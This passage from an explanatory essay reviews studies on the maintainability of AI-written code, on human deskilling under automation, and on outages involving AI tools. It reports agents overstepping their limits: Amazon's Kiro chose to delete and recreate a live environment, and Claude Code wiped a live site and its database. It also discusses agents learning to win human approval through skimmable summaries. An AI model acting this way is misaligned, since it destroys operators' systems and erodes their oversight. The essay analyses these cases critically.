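The researchers randomly assigned who extended which code, but not who used AI in the first phase. They gave the AI assistants to people who already liked working with them, and more of these people were Java beginners. Part of the analysis adjusted for Java skill, but a clear difference in the second phase could still have come from differences between the first-phase programmers rather than from the AI.

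The participants also worked in late 2024, mostly with autocomplete and chat tools, and none handed the whole task to an agent. Two people who let AI do most of the work added 3,094 and 10,788 lines of code, while the median for AI users was 123. About 90% of the longer solution was comments, tests and a large library. Both solutions got the highest CodeHealth scores in the first phase, so the next developer may find each file easy to read but have far more files to read. The second phase couldn't show how much this matters in a large system, because the original application had only about 2,500 lines.

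### When an agent takes over

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, used AI agents as the second developer. Their method, CodeThread, starts with a real software project and change request, such as a bug report. The researchers delete the contents of selected functions, and an agent rewrites them from a description. This produces two versions of the program, one with the original human code and one with the agent's, and both pass the tests for what the program already did. The agent then tries to make the requested change to each version, and the project's tests show whether it succeeded.

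The researchers tested four models on four sets of tasks. In 12 of these 16 combinations, the model succeeded less often when it built on agent code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for the Chinese model GLM 4.7 on a set of longer tasks from professional software. In three combinations the model did better on agent code, and in one there was no difference. But two of the task sets had only 16 and 32 tasks that all four models could be compared on, so a single task moved the result by 6 or 3 points. Adding up all 406 shared tasks gives a steadier picture:

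| Model | Tasks solved on human code | Tasks solved on agent code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 216 (53%) | 191 (47%) |
| GPT-5 | 187 (46%) | 187 (46%) |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 (52%) | 173 (43%) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 (53%) | 192 (47%) |

The average drop is about 5 points, and GPT-5 has none.

Patel and colleagues then looked at the cases where the model succeeded on one version and failed on the other. Usual measures of the initial code, such as its length and number of branches, did not predict which version the model would fail on. But when the agent had changed how the program handled bad input or errors, the odds that the model would succeed only on the human version were 1.83 times as high.

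Suppose a programmer at the charity wrote a function that looks up a payment's date and stops with an error if the date is missing. An AI agent rewrites it to return a blank instead. Both versions pass the tests because every payment in the tests has a date. Later, someone adds a monthly report, and it omits undated payments without showing an error. Counting lines or branches would hardly distinguish the two versions.

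When the researchers asked an AI judge to trace failed tests back to such changes, it found a connection in only 20.6% of cases.

CodeThread isolates the effect of authorship better than *Echoes of AI* does, because the same model attempts the same change to both versions. But the comparison probably favours the human code. The project's developers wrote the later tests for a program containing the human code, so the agent's version might fail a test merely for being different. The projects are also public, so the models may have seen the original code in training. Both problems would exaggerate the drop. But the experiment stops after one follow-on change, and small differences might add up over many.

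The two experiments don't contradict each other. *Echoes of AI* could have missed an effect as small as the 5-point drop, and human developers may notice odd error handling that an agent would build on. Nobody has run CodeThread with people making the second change.

### What happened in real projects

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They matched these with 1,380 similar projects that did not adopt it and compared how the two groups changed over time. This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a project's complexity score goes from 1,000 to 1,700 after it adopts Cursor, while the score of similar projects goes from 1,000 to 1,200. The estimated effect of Cursor is

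1,700 / 1,200 − 1 ≈ 42%

Code complexity, a score that rises with branches and loops, especially when one is inside another, increased by an estimated 41.6%. Warnings from an automated scan rose by 30%. The projects also produced new code faster, but only for the first two months.

Larger programs have more branches and warnings. When He and colleagues adjusted for the amount of code in a separate analysis, the effect on warnings disappeared and the effect on complexity fell to 9%. So the projects mainly had more code, and that code was somewhat more complex than its length would explain.

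Comparing changes over time removes the effect of anything constant, such as a project's programming language, but not the effect of something that happened at the same time as adoption. A team might adopt Cursor because it is about to build a large new feature, which would have made the program more complex anyway. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, and the effects were larger where Cursor users wrote most of the code. Both facts make it more likely, but not certain, that Cursor was the cause. Many projects in both groups probably used other AI tools too, so the study compares Cursor with ordinary practice in 2025, not with programming without AI.

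No one tested whether the code was harder to change, either. He et al. found that projects added less code after their complexity scores rose, which suggests that the score measures something that slows people down. But they estimate that complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel out the speed gained from Cursor. They think many developers also got frustrated with the tool and used it less.

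*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) used the same method to study agents that submit their own changes to a project. Complexity rose by about 39% and warnings by about 18%. The increase in complexity is therefore unlikely to be specific to Cursor, but the teams again chose when to start using AI. The speed gains were large only in projects with no earlier sign of AI use.

*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025), a study from Tilburg University, mostly avoids this problem. GitHub released a preview of its Copilot assistant in June 2021 and endorsed it for only some programming languages. The researchers compared Microsoft's open-source projects in those languages with its projects in other languages. A team's enthusiasm for AI in 2021 can't explain which language its project already used. But anything else that affected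 the endorsed languages at the time could look like an effect of Copilot, and the comparison doesn't identify which developers used it.

The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits (saved sets of changes). The core contributors reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits. Proposed changes needed 2.4% more rework before the projects accepted them. This decline in quality is small, so most of the extra burden seems to have come from the number of changes. The 19% drop is in the code experienced people wrote, and a project may benefit when they spend more time reviewing. A conference version has a more cautious title, *AI-assisted programming may decrease the productivity of experienced developers* (2025). The 2021 tool mostly completed lines of code, so the study provides little evidence about the code that agents write now.

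### Which changes did projects undo?

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed code changes for 90 days after projects accepted them. The changes came from five AI agents and from people, and were submitted between December 2024 and July 2025. One measure was how often somebody later reverted (undid) a change.

| Author | Accepted changes | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
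| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance would explain. Agents' changes were also less likely to contain a suspected security weakness (2.9%, compared with 4.6% for people), although the rate for Claude Code was 9.5%.

These figures don't show that Codex writes better code than people do, because users decide which jobs to give it. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) found that developers mainly use agents for repetitive, well-structured tasks. They compared 2,275 accepted changes by agents with 2,275 by people and found that the agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs, or slightly less likely. If the agents had easier jobs, they could still write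 worse code than people would on the same jobs.

Reviewers had also removed some of the worst code before the 90 days began. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites a study in which 9.9% of the methods (named blocks of code) that agents wrote did not survive review. Most of the agent changes Kraishan studied came from projects that weren't in the human sample, so differences between projects may explain part of the gap.

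Kraishan's measure of later upkeep also needs careful reading, because it depends on the length of the change. It counts later commits to the file that a change affected most and divides them by the number of lines in the change. One later commit therefore counts as 2 per 100 lines after a 50-line change, but 0.2 after a 500-line change. Claude Code had a median of 0.5 commits per 100 lines, compared with 5.3 for people, but its typical change had 495 lines, and a person's had 52. Claude Code's low figure is at least partly a result of its long changes.

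### Worse code or more code?

He et al. found that complexity rose by 41.6%, while Kraishan found little extra maintenance. The results differ partly because He et al. added up complexity over a whole project, while Kraishan counted problems per change or per line.

Suppose a team writes 10,000 lines of code a year, and every 1,000 lines lead to five repairs, so it has 50 repairs to make. With AI, it writes 15,000 lines of the same quality and has 75 repairs to make. Each line is as easy to maintain as before, but the team has 50% more maintenance to do. It may accept that if the extra code is useful.

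The projects also differed. All of Kraishan's had more than 100 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. Half of the projects that adopted Cursor had 51 stars or fewer, and half had no more than three contributors. Small teams may have less time to review what an agent writes. Kraishan's 90-day period is also too short to reveal design problems that appear only when someone tries to extend the code a year later.

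On this evidence, AI-assisted code from 2024 and 2025 was probably about as easy to maintain, line for line, as human code. CodeThread is the best evidence that agent code is somewhat harder to maintain, at least for other agents. There is stronger evidence that projects using AI accumulate more code and more complexity. Models have improved a lot since these studies, which should make each line better but gives teams no reason to write less code.

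### Does complexity build up when nobody feels it?

People usually simplify a system when its complexity gets in their way. If an AI deals with the complexity for them, they have less reason to bother. Let h be the monthly cost of working with a messy system, m the number of months the owner expects to keep using it, and k the cost of tidying it up. Tidying pays when

h × m > k

Suppose the charity's bookkeeper loses two hours a month to the forty rules. At £20 an hour, that costs the charity £480 over the next year, so it is worth paying a contractor £300 to simplify them. If the assistant handles the rules and the bookkeeper loses only 15 minutes a month, the cost falls to £60 a year. Paying the contractor is no longer worthwhile, so the charity keeps the forty rules and the assistant adds more.

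This could go on until the assistant has trouble. If the bookkeeper can keep track of 50 rules and the assistant 500, nobody feels much pressure to simplify until the ledger has about ten times as many rules as she could take over. A model that can manage 5,000 would remove the pressure again. The £5 doesn't include the cost of a ledger that no person can repair, because the charity doesn't pay that cost until the assistant fails.

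Haldar argues in *The Complexity Ratchet* that technology has often worked this way. Spreadsheets made complicated finance easier, so people created more of it, and the world ended up needing more accountants. Haldar also doubts that laws would run to thousands of pages without word processors. Once such structures exist, people need machines to maintain them. The essay is mainly about jobs, and Haldar thinks the need for accountants is a hopeful sign. It also considers that AI might manage the new complexity by itself, in which case the number of accountants could fall, as the number of farmers did when machines took over their work. The essay has no data on how much complexity spreadsheets caused, and some of that complexity was surely worth having, since a charity with forty rules may have forty kinds of expense.

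AI can also make tidying cheaper. If the assistant could simplify the rules for £50, including the bookkeeper's time to check the result, the charity should still do it, even though the mess now costs only £60 a year. AI has cut the cost of living with the mess by seven eighths, from £480 to £60. For tidying to remain worthwhile, AI must also cut its cost by more than four fifths, from £300 to less than £60. Whether complexity builds up therefore depends on how far each cost falls.

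Some evidence suggests that AI helps with small clean-ups. The application in *Echoes of AI* had one tangled search function that everyone in the first phase had to modify. Of the solutions written with AI, 72% removed the tangle, compared with 46% of those written without it. But developers without AI did more of the larger reorganisation, moving an average of 1.9 functions from one part of the program to another, compared with 0.2 for AI users. Parnas recommended dividing a program into parts that people can change separately, which requires this larger reorganisation. The two groups had chosen their way of working, so the difference may reflect their habits more than their tools.

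Owners might also have more reason to tidy their code if AI agents worked much better in tidy code. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) tested this by giving agents 33 tasks in six pairs of programs, each pair made up of a cleaner and a messier version. In the cleaner versions, agents made about a third fewer return visits to files they had already edited, but they completed the tasks just as reliably in both. Messy code therefore made the agents less efficient without making their results visibly worse. A company that pays for every token has a reason to care about that inefficiency, but a finance officer with a fixed monthly subscription probably wouldn't notice it.

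*SlopCodeBench* (2026) tested how agents extend their own code, using 36 programming problems whose requirements grew in stages. As the agents worked, more of their code became redundant, and complexity became concentrated in fewer places. Both problems grew faster than in a sample of real-world Python projects. Prompts designed to improve the code made the agents' initial code better but didn't stop the decline. The best agent passed only 14.8% of the 196 stages, so the results come from agents that were struggling with the work, and stronger models have come out since. The test also had no project owner who could stop the work and ask for a clean-up.

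None of these studies followed owners to see whether AI made them put off simplifying their systems. The field studies fit that explanation, but they fit a simpler one just as well, that AI writes code quickly and longer programs are more complex. Programmers who still read their code have a reason to object when it gets worse, and the slower output He and colleagues found suggests that complexity still hinders them. The argument is more convincing for people like the finance officer, who sees the answers but not the rules behind them.

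She may also find that tidying the ledger still takes a lot of work, even if the assistant makes the changes in seconds. Somebody has to check that the simplified ledger still gives the right totals and that nobody needed the rules the assistant removed. If one of those rules stopped a hotel bill from being counted twice, the next accounts could be wrong. As long as nobody at the charity can tell which rules matter, keeping all forty will seem safer.

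## Do people lose the skill and understanding they need to take over?

If the assistant can't sort out the forty rules, someone at the charity has to do it by hand. The bookkeeper seems the obvious choice, having kept the ledger for years before the charity started using the assistant, but may not have opened the ledger for two years.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in process plants and cockpits. Engineers automate whatever they can specify and leave the rest to people, including the job of taking over when the automation fails. A person who takes over needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong, but has had less practice because the automation does the routine work.

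Bainbridge warned that an experienced operator who has only watched the controls for a long time may be a beginner again. Beginners overshoot and have to correct, while experienced operators change a plant's output with a few smooth adjustments. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. A course can't replace practice, since people learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to find out.

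Automation can also hide the fault that someone needs to fix. A controller that compensates for a leak keeps the readings normal until it can no longer compensate. An AI assistant does something similar when a supplier renames a column and it uses another one without telling anyone. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

Even with more practice, the best operator can't check each decision as it happens if a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster. Bainbridge thought people could then judge only whether the results seemed acceptable, which is roughly what the finance officer does when she compares a total with the bank statements.

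She does have more time than a plant operator, because she rarely has to fix a wrong total within seconds. She can spend a morning finding out what state the ledger is in, but she can't acquire years of knowledge about it in that time. Bainbridge's paper is mostly reasoning with brief references to other work, so evidence of how much skill and understanding people lose has to come from other sources.

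### Pilots and doctors

In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, had them stop flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at the thinking involved, such as recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

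For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. The pilots flew regularly but left much of the work to computers. They averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, but only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. The flight director shows a pilot which control movements to make. The pilots still flew reasonably well by hand. While arriving at an airport, they missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds without these aids and 4 of 48 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

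The pilots had more trouble when they had to do the mental work that the computer usually does. None of them practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer. When the researchers asked them to do it, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. When they had steered by hand along a route the computer had worked out, their misses on arrival averaged 732 feet. The researchers also turned off the system that warns of instrument failures, and the pilots had difficulty recognising the failures themselves.

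These pilots had not taken the same test earlier in their careers, so the study can't prove that they got worse. But all 16 said they had trained a lot with radio beacons, so they probably once had the skill. They were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the autopilot was on, compared with 7% when they flew without the aids. Pilots whose minds wandered more during automated flight tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. Following what the automation does may therefore preserve some skill, although conscientious pilots might just be better at both.

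Keeping a ledger mostly takes the kind of skill the pilots lost. The bookkeeper will probably remember how to add up a column, but may forget that one branch records train tickets under "field costs".

In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues looked for a similar loss in doctors. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it.

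A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. After the centres introduced the AI, they randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it, according to the date. That makes the later examinations comparable with each other, but not with the earlier ones, and there was no group of doctors who never got the AI. Critics noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled afterwards, so the doctors may have been rushed. Even with the AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, which suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed.

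The doctors also kept doing many examinations without AI, so they never stopped practising. If the AI did cause the drop, they may have come to expect its help and looked less carefully. People can probably correct a habit like that faster than they can relearn a skill.

### The theory behind a program

Even a good programmer may be lost in an unfamiliar program. Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, explained why in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). People who build a program have what he called a theory of it. They can say why each part is the way it is, and they can see how to fit in something new.

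One of Naur's examples is a compiler that another group of programmers had to extend. They had the code, full documentation and advice from its original builders, but they still proposed changes that would have spoiled its design, ignoring features that the documentation discussed at length. The builders saw the problem at once and found simple solutions. Naur concluded that a program's text and documents can't fully convey its theory. If he was right, asking an AI to document the forty rules would only partly help the bookkeeper.

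In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) uses Naur's idea to explain how teams that work with AI accumulate cognitive debt, the loss of their shared understanding. People who write code by hand, even messy code, have to work out part of how it fits together, but they may skip that work if they accept the same code from an AI.

Storey saw a case of this in a course in which student teams built software products. By the eighth week, one team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code at first, but when Storey talked it through with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. They hadn't written down their reasons either, which Storey calls intent debt.

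Willison (2026), an experienced programmer, similarly reports "getting lost in my own projects" and being less able to decide what to do next after he had AI build whole features and did not review the code. These accounts show that the problem occurs, but not how often or how much of it AI causes. Student teams also lost track of their software before AI. Storey agrees that cognitive debt is not new, but she thinks AI makes it build up faster and makes it harder to detect.

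Some readers of Storey's earlier post on the subject replied that ordinary engineering discipline, in the form of clear specifications, reviews and tests, would prevent the problem. In a follow-up, Storey agrees in principle but points out that AI has changed the incentives. When new code takes very little effort to produce, even a disciplined team has to slow down deliberately to keep up with it.

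People may also be able to understand a program without having written it. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of professional developers, links incomplete checking to a loss of comprehension, but identifies shared team conventions as another way to understand code. If the charity required every rule to state which payments it changes and why, in the same format, a new bookkeeper who had read five of the rules would know how to read the other thirty-five.

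### Learning something new with an assistant

If Storey's explanation is right, people should learn less when an AI writes the code. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised trial with 52 developers. None of them had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and they had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

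It is hard to keep participants in a trial like this from using AI when they are supposed to work without it. In the first pilot, 35% of them used it anyway, so the researchers moved to a different recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check whether participants were using AI.

People with the AI assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without it, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Either way, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The assistant saved about two minutes, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors. People without AI ran into a median of three errors while working, compared with one for people with AI. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned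 from fixing their errors.

The results also depended on how people used the assistant. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six groups:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
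| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three groups averaged about 69%, as much as people without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked good questions may have been more interested in Trio or better at learning to begin with, so we can't conclude from these scores that asking for explanations cancels out the harm.

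The trial lasted about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the tasks. The participants were learning a library they might never need again, so they had less reason to study it than they would at work. An agent that does the whole job might leave people with even less understanding than a chat assistant does. Shen and Tamkin expect this but did not test it. The participants also failed to gain a new skill rather than losing one they already had. They are more like a new finance officer who has only ever asked the assistant than the bookkeeper who has stopped practising.

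In a later experiment, reported in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave 55 students three short programming tasks to do with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT users wrote better code, scoring 89% against 69%. But they remembered less about the tasks and their solutions, scoring 41% against 53% immediately afterwards and 39% against 52% two days later. Both groups forgot very little between the two tests, so the ChatGPT users had learned less while doing the tasks.

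But Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier experiment in which AI improved the code of beginners learning Python and made no significant difference to what they retained, immediately or a week later.

### Understanding code that an AI helped to write

Someone who takes over a program needs to understand that particular program. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested how well people understand code they have just produced. Each of 35 students, academics and developers wrote one short piece of Java code by hand and another with a chatbot. For a third piece, they read only a description of what it should do. The researchers then planted four or five faults in each piece and, without warning, asked the participants to find them.

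| Code | Planted faults found | Estimated time per fault found |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

People understood the chatbot's code less well than code they wrote by hand, but much better than unfamiliar code. The difference in time between handwritten and chatbot code is barely statistically significant (p = 0.043), while the advantage over unfamiliar code is much clearer.

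The chatbot also saved people about ten minutes of programming per task, while searching its code for faults took them only half a minute longer than searching their own. At that rate, they would have to search the code about 20 times before the extra searching used up the time saved. But people missed 20% of the faults in the chatbot's code, compared with 11.5% in their own, and the harm from a single missed fault in a payment system can far outweigh a saving of ten minutes.

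Ten participants admitted checking the chatbot's code only superficially. One said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." The programs were tiny, though, and people searched them in the same session. Several participants expected the gap to grow with the size of the task.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students a larger task, which was to build a web game that was a variation on tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent that edited the code directly. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write most of the game themselves. The study had no comparison group working without AI.

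The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions testing their understanding of their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. When everyone then had to add features to their game using only the restricted chatbot, the two groups did about equally well.

Balepur and colleagues think the agent's users made up for their weaker understanding by starting with better code. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent's users did worse at extending it. But the better first version was a benefit of using the agent, so a client who wanted a working game would have no reason to adjust for it. The adjustment matters more for someone who takes over after many changes, when a good start may no longer help.

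The experiment also casts some doubt on whether asking for explanations protects people. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code got about 64% of the questions right, while the 25 who pasted in the requirements got about 65%. The seven students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time got 78%, compared with 62% for the six who let them through automatically, but the first group already knew more about web programming. These groups, like Shen and Tamkin's, are too small to settle the matter.

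AI seems to do less harm when people use it to read existing code. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people scored 3.22 on a comprehension quiz after using AI and 3.23 without it. Scores were high in both conditions, so the quiz may have been too easy to reveal a difference. The AI users also reacted 11.2% more slowly to a separate signal, which suggests a higher mental load, although they did not report a heavier workload. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) had people change existing programs with GitHub Copilot. They worked faster and passed more tests. Their comprehension did not detectably improve, but that isn't evidence that it declined.

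Oertel and colleagues mention another study, with 21 people, that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. Together, these experiments suggest that people understand less when an AI writes new code for them. How much this hinders them later depends on what they have to do with the code. In the one experiment that asked people to extend the code without the agent, it hindered them little.

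### When only the hard cases are left

Suppose five on-call engineers, who respond when a system fails, share 100 failures a year. Each deals with 20, and most are routine, such as a full disk. If an agent learns to fix 90 of the 100, each engineer deals with only two a year, both of which the agent couldn't fix. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

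This would probably lengthen repairs, as Ginac predicts for teams that rely heavily on AI, but longer repairs alone would not prove that engineers had lost skill. Suppose a routine failure takes ten minutes to fix and a hard one takes three hours. Before the agent arrives, the average is

(90 × 10 + 10 × 180) / 100 = 27 minutes

Afterwards, the engineers average 180 minutes, even if they are as good as before. To tell whether they had got worse, someone would have to compare their times on equally hard failures.

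Companies that sell incident drills and on-call software also warn that engineers will lose their skills, and they have a commercial interest in saying so. They could still be right, since Bainbridge made the same argument without such an interest. But the pilots' results are better evidence for it than vendors' accounts of their customers.

An agent can also make rare failures easier to handle, for instance by collecting the relevant logs before the engineer starts investigating. This helps with Bainbridge's problem of finding out what the system is doing right now, but it helps less with judging whether the agent has collected the right logs, which takes knowledge of the system.

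### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues think AI agents turn Bainbridge's irony into a cycle. They sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument has four steps:

1. As agents do more of the work, people spend more time approving it and less time doing it.
2. They therefore lose the skill and judgement that good oversight requires.
3. They approve more of the agents' mistakes.
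4. Developers use people's approval to train and evaluate agents, so the agents get better at winning approval, for example with confident summaries that are easy to skim. People then check even less.

The evidence for step 1 is good. Agents constantly ask for approval, and many of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed often gave it without looking closely.

Step 2 has direct support from fields other than software, especially from the pilots who stopped flying for four months. In Shen and Tamkin's trial and the student experiments, people failed to learn, which matters for beginners but doesn't show that experts get worse. None of these experiments tested experienced developers before and after months of supervising agents, which would be necessary to show that.

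Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT had weaker connections between brain regions than people who wrote without it. The study started with 54 people, and 18 took part in the last session. It measured brain activity during the task, so it is weak evidence of a lasting loss of ability.

Casner and colleagues' results suggest that step 2 is also too sweeping. The pilots who kept their minds on the flight while the computer flew did better at the thinking tasks. If inattention caused the difference, attentive overseers may lose much less skill. But staying attentive is hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour.

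The best evidence for step 3 is Oertel and colleagues' finding that people miss more faults in code they know less well. This finding is about knowledge of one program, not a general decline in judgement. A developer who knows little about an agent's latest change may still be as good a programmer as ever.

Step 4 is the most speculative, and Mitchell and colleagues call the cycle "potential". They cite evidence that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, so training on human approval could plausibly reward the wrong things. But nobody has shown that tired or deskilled overseers have made agents worse this way. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems. They see this as a further loss of human correction, but it also weakens the cycle, because a careless human approval has less effect on the next model.

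Adaptation alone won't preserve a skill that nobody uses. The pilots had years to get used to their flight computers, and they seem to have adapted by letting the computers navigate. One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, by learning how far to trust them. Mitchell and colleagues make a fair point about checking when they reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions and asks for permission as it goes. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve.

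Researchers have also done little to study the long-term effects. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found none on deskilling. The search left out most of the journals and conferences where psychologists and software researchers publish, so it understates the total. But even the experiments on software tested people within minutes or days of using AI, so they don't show what happens to someone like the bookkeeper, who has been away from the ledger for two years.

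## What happens when the AI fails or is taken away?

The bookkeeper's lapsed knowledge does the charity no harm until it has to manage without the assistant. That could happen if the assistant breaks the ledger, its provider has an outage, or the charity has to stop using it. Larger organisations have faced all three problems since 2025, and hidden complexity made only some of these cases worse.

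### Amazon's outages

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. Four people told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption to a service used by customers. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports this account and Amazon's reply. A senior AWS employee said there had been at least two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let an agent work without intervening.

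Amazon blames user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls". It says the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers asked about it. Kiro asks for permission by default, but the engineer had broader access rights than expected. Amazon says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and it denies that a second event affected AWS.

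These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the access rights made the deletion possible and Kiro chose to delete. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required, and Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. A second reviewer can catch a person's mistake as well as an agent's, so the new rule doesn't show which of them was at fault, although according to The Decoder it fits poorly with blaming the user. Somebody did not know how much the engineer's account was allowed to do. Access rights confused people long before AI, but an agent that inherits them can act on them before anyone notices.

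In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a week. During one, shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting about them. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers then needed a senior engineer to approve any change they made with AI.

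Amazon denies introducing new approval rules for AI-assisted work. It says none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Even in Amazon's account, the incident illustrates the danger of hiding detail. An engineer who opened the wiki might have seen that it was old, but the tool's advice may have given no sign of that. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" because its systems let one team's mistake spread further than they should have, but the bad advice can still explain the mistake itself. Outsiders can't check how much AI contributed to the other incidents, and Amazon has a reason to play down AI's role because it sells AI coding tools.

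*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code when a setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which parts were live. It deleted the real site, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both plan and carry out the changes. He recovered the data with help from AWS support because, as with the Replit deletion, the agent had not destroyed every copy.

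Such cases don't show how often AI causes outages, and the figures that companies publish are little help. Nolan cites several:

- CodeRabbit, which sells code review, found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written changes as in human ones, in a sample of 470.
- Apiiro, a security firm, found that developers using AI introduced roughly ten times as many security issues as others.
- In a survey by the cloud company Fastly, nearly 30% of senior developers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved them.

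CodeRabbit and Apiiro sell products to address the problems they count. Neither they nor the survey counted outages. An issue might be a confusing name that never causes a failure, and Apiiro's higher count may partly reflect developers writing more code with AI. The survey also relies on people's own estimates of time saved, and developers may remember a recent day spent repairing an agent's work better than the days when everything went smoothly.

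### When the service goes down

AI services go down, but the public figures on outages are mostly counts of user complaints. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* uses data from Downdetector, a site where people report problems with online services. Users filed 314,996 reports about Claude in the first three months of 2026, after almost none in early 2025. They filed about 68,000 about ChatGPT on 2 December 2025 alone. These numbers rise when a service gets more users, even if it fails no more often. ChatGPT's typical daily count fell from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 a year later, even as its use grew, which suggests it became more reliable.

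When an AI service fails, the cause may have little to do with the model. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents in language-model services into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and day-to-day operations. Users may also depend on companies they have never heard of. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services.

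Few researchers have measured what an outage does to people's work. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea, most of them students, to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary. Participants put tasks off, accepted lower standards in their writing and misjudged how long things would take. A junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". But participants also said they understood their work better when they had to reason it through, and some got more useful help from other people than they had from a model.

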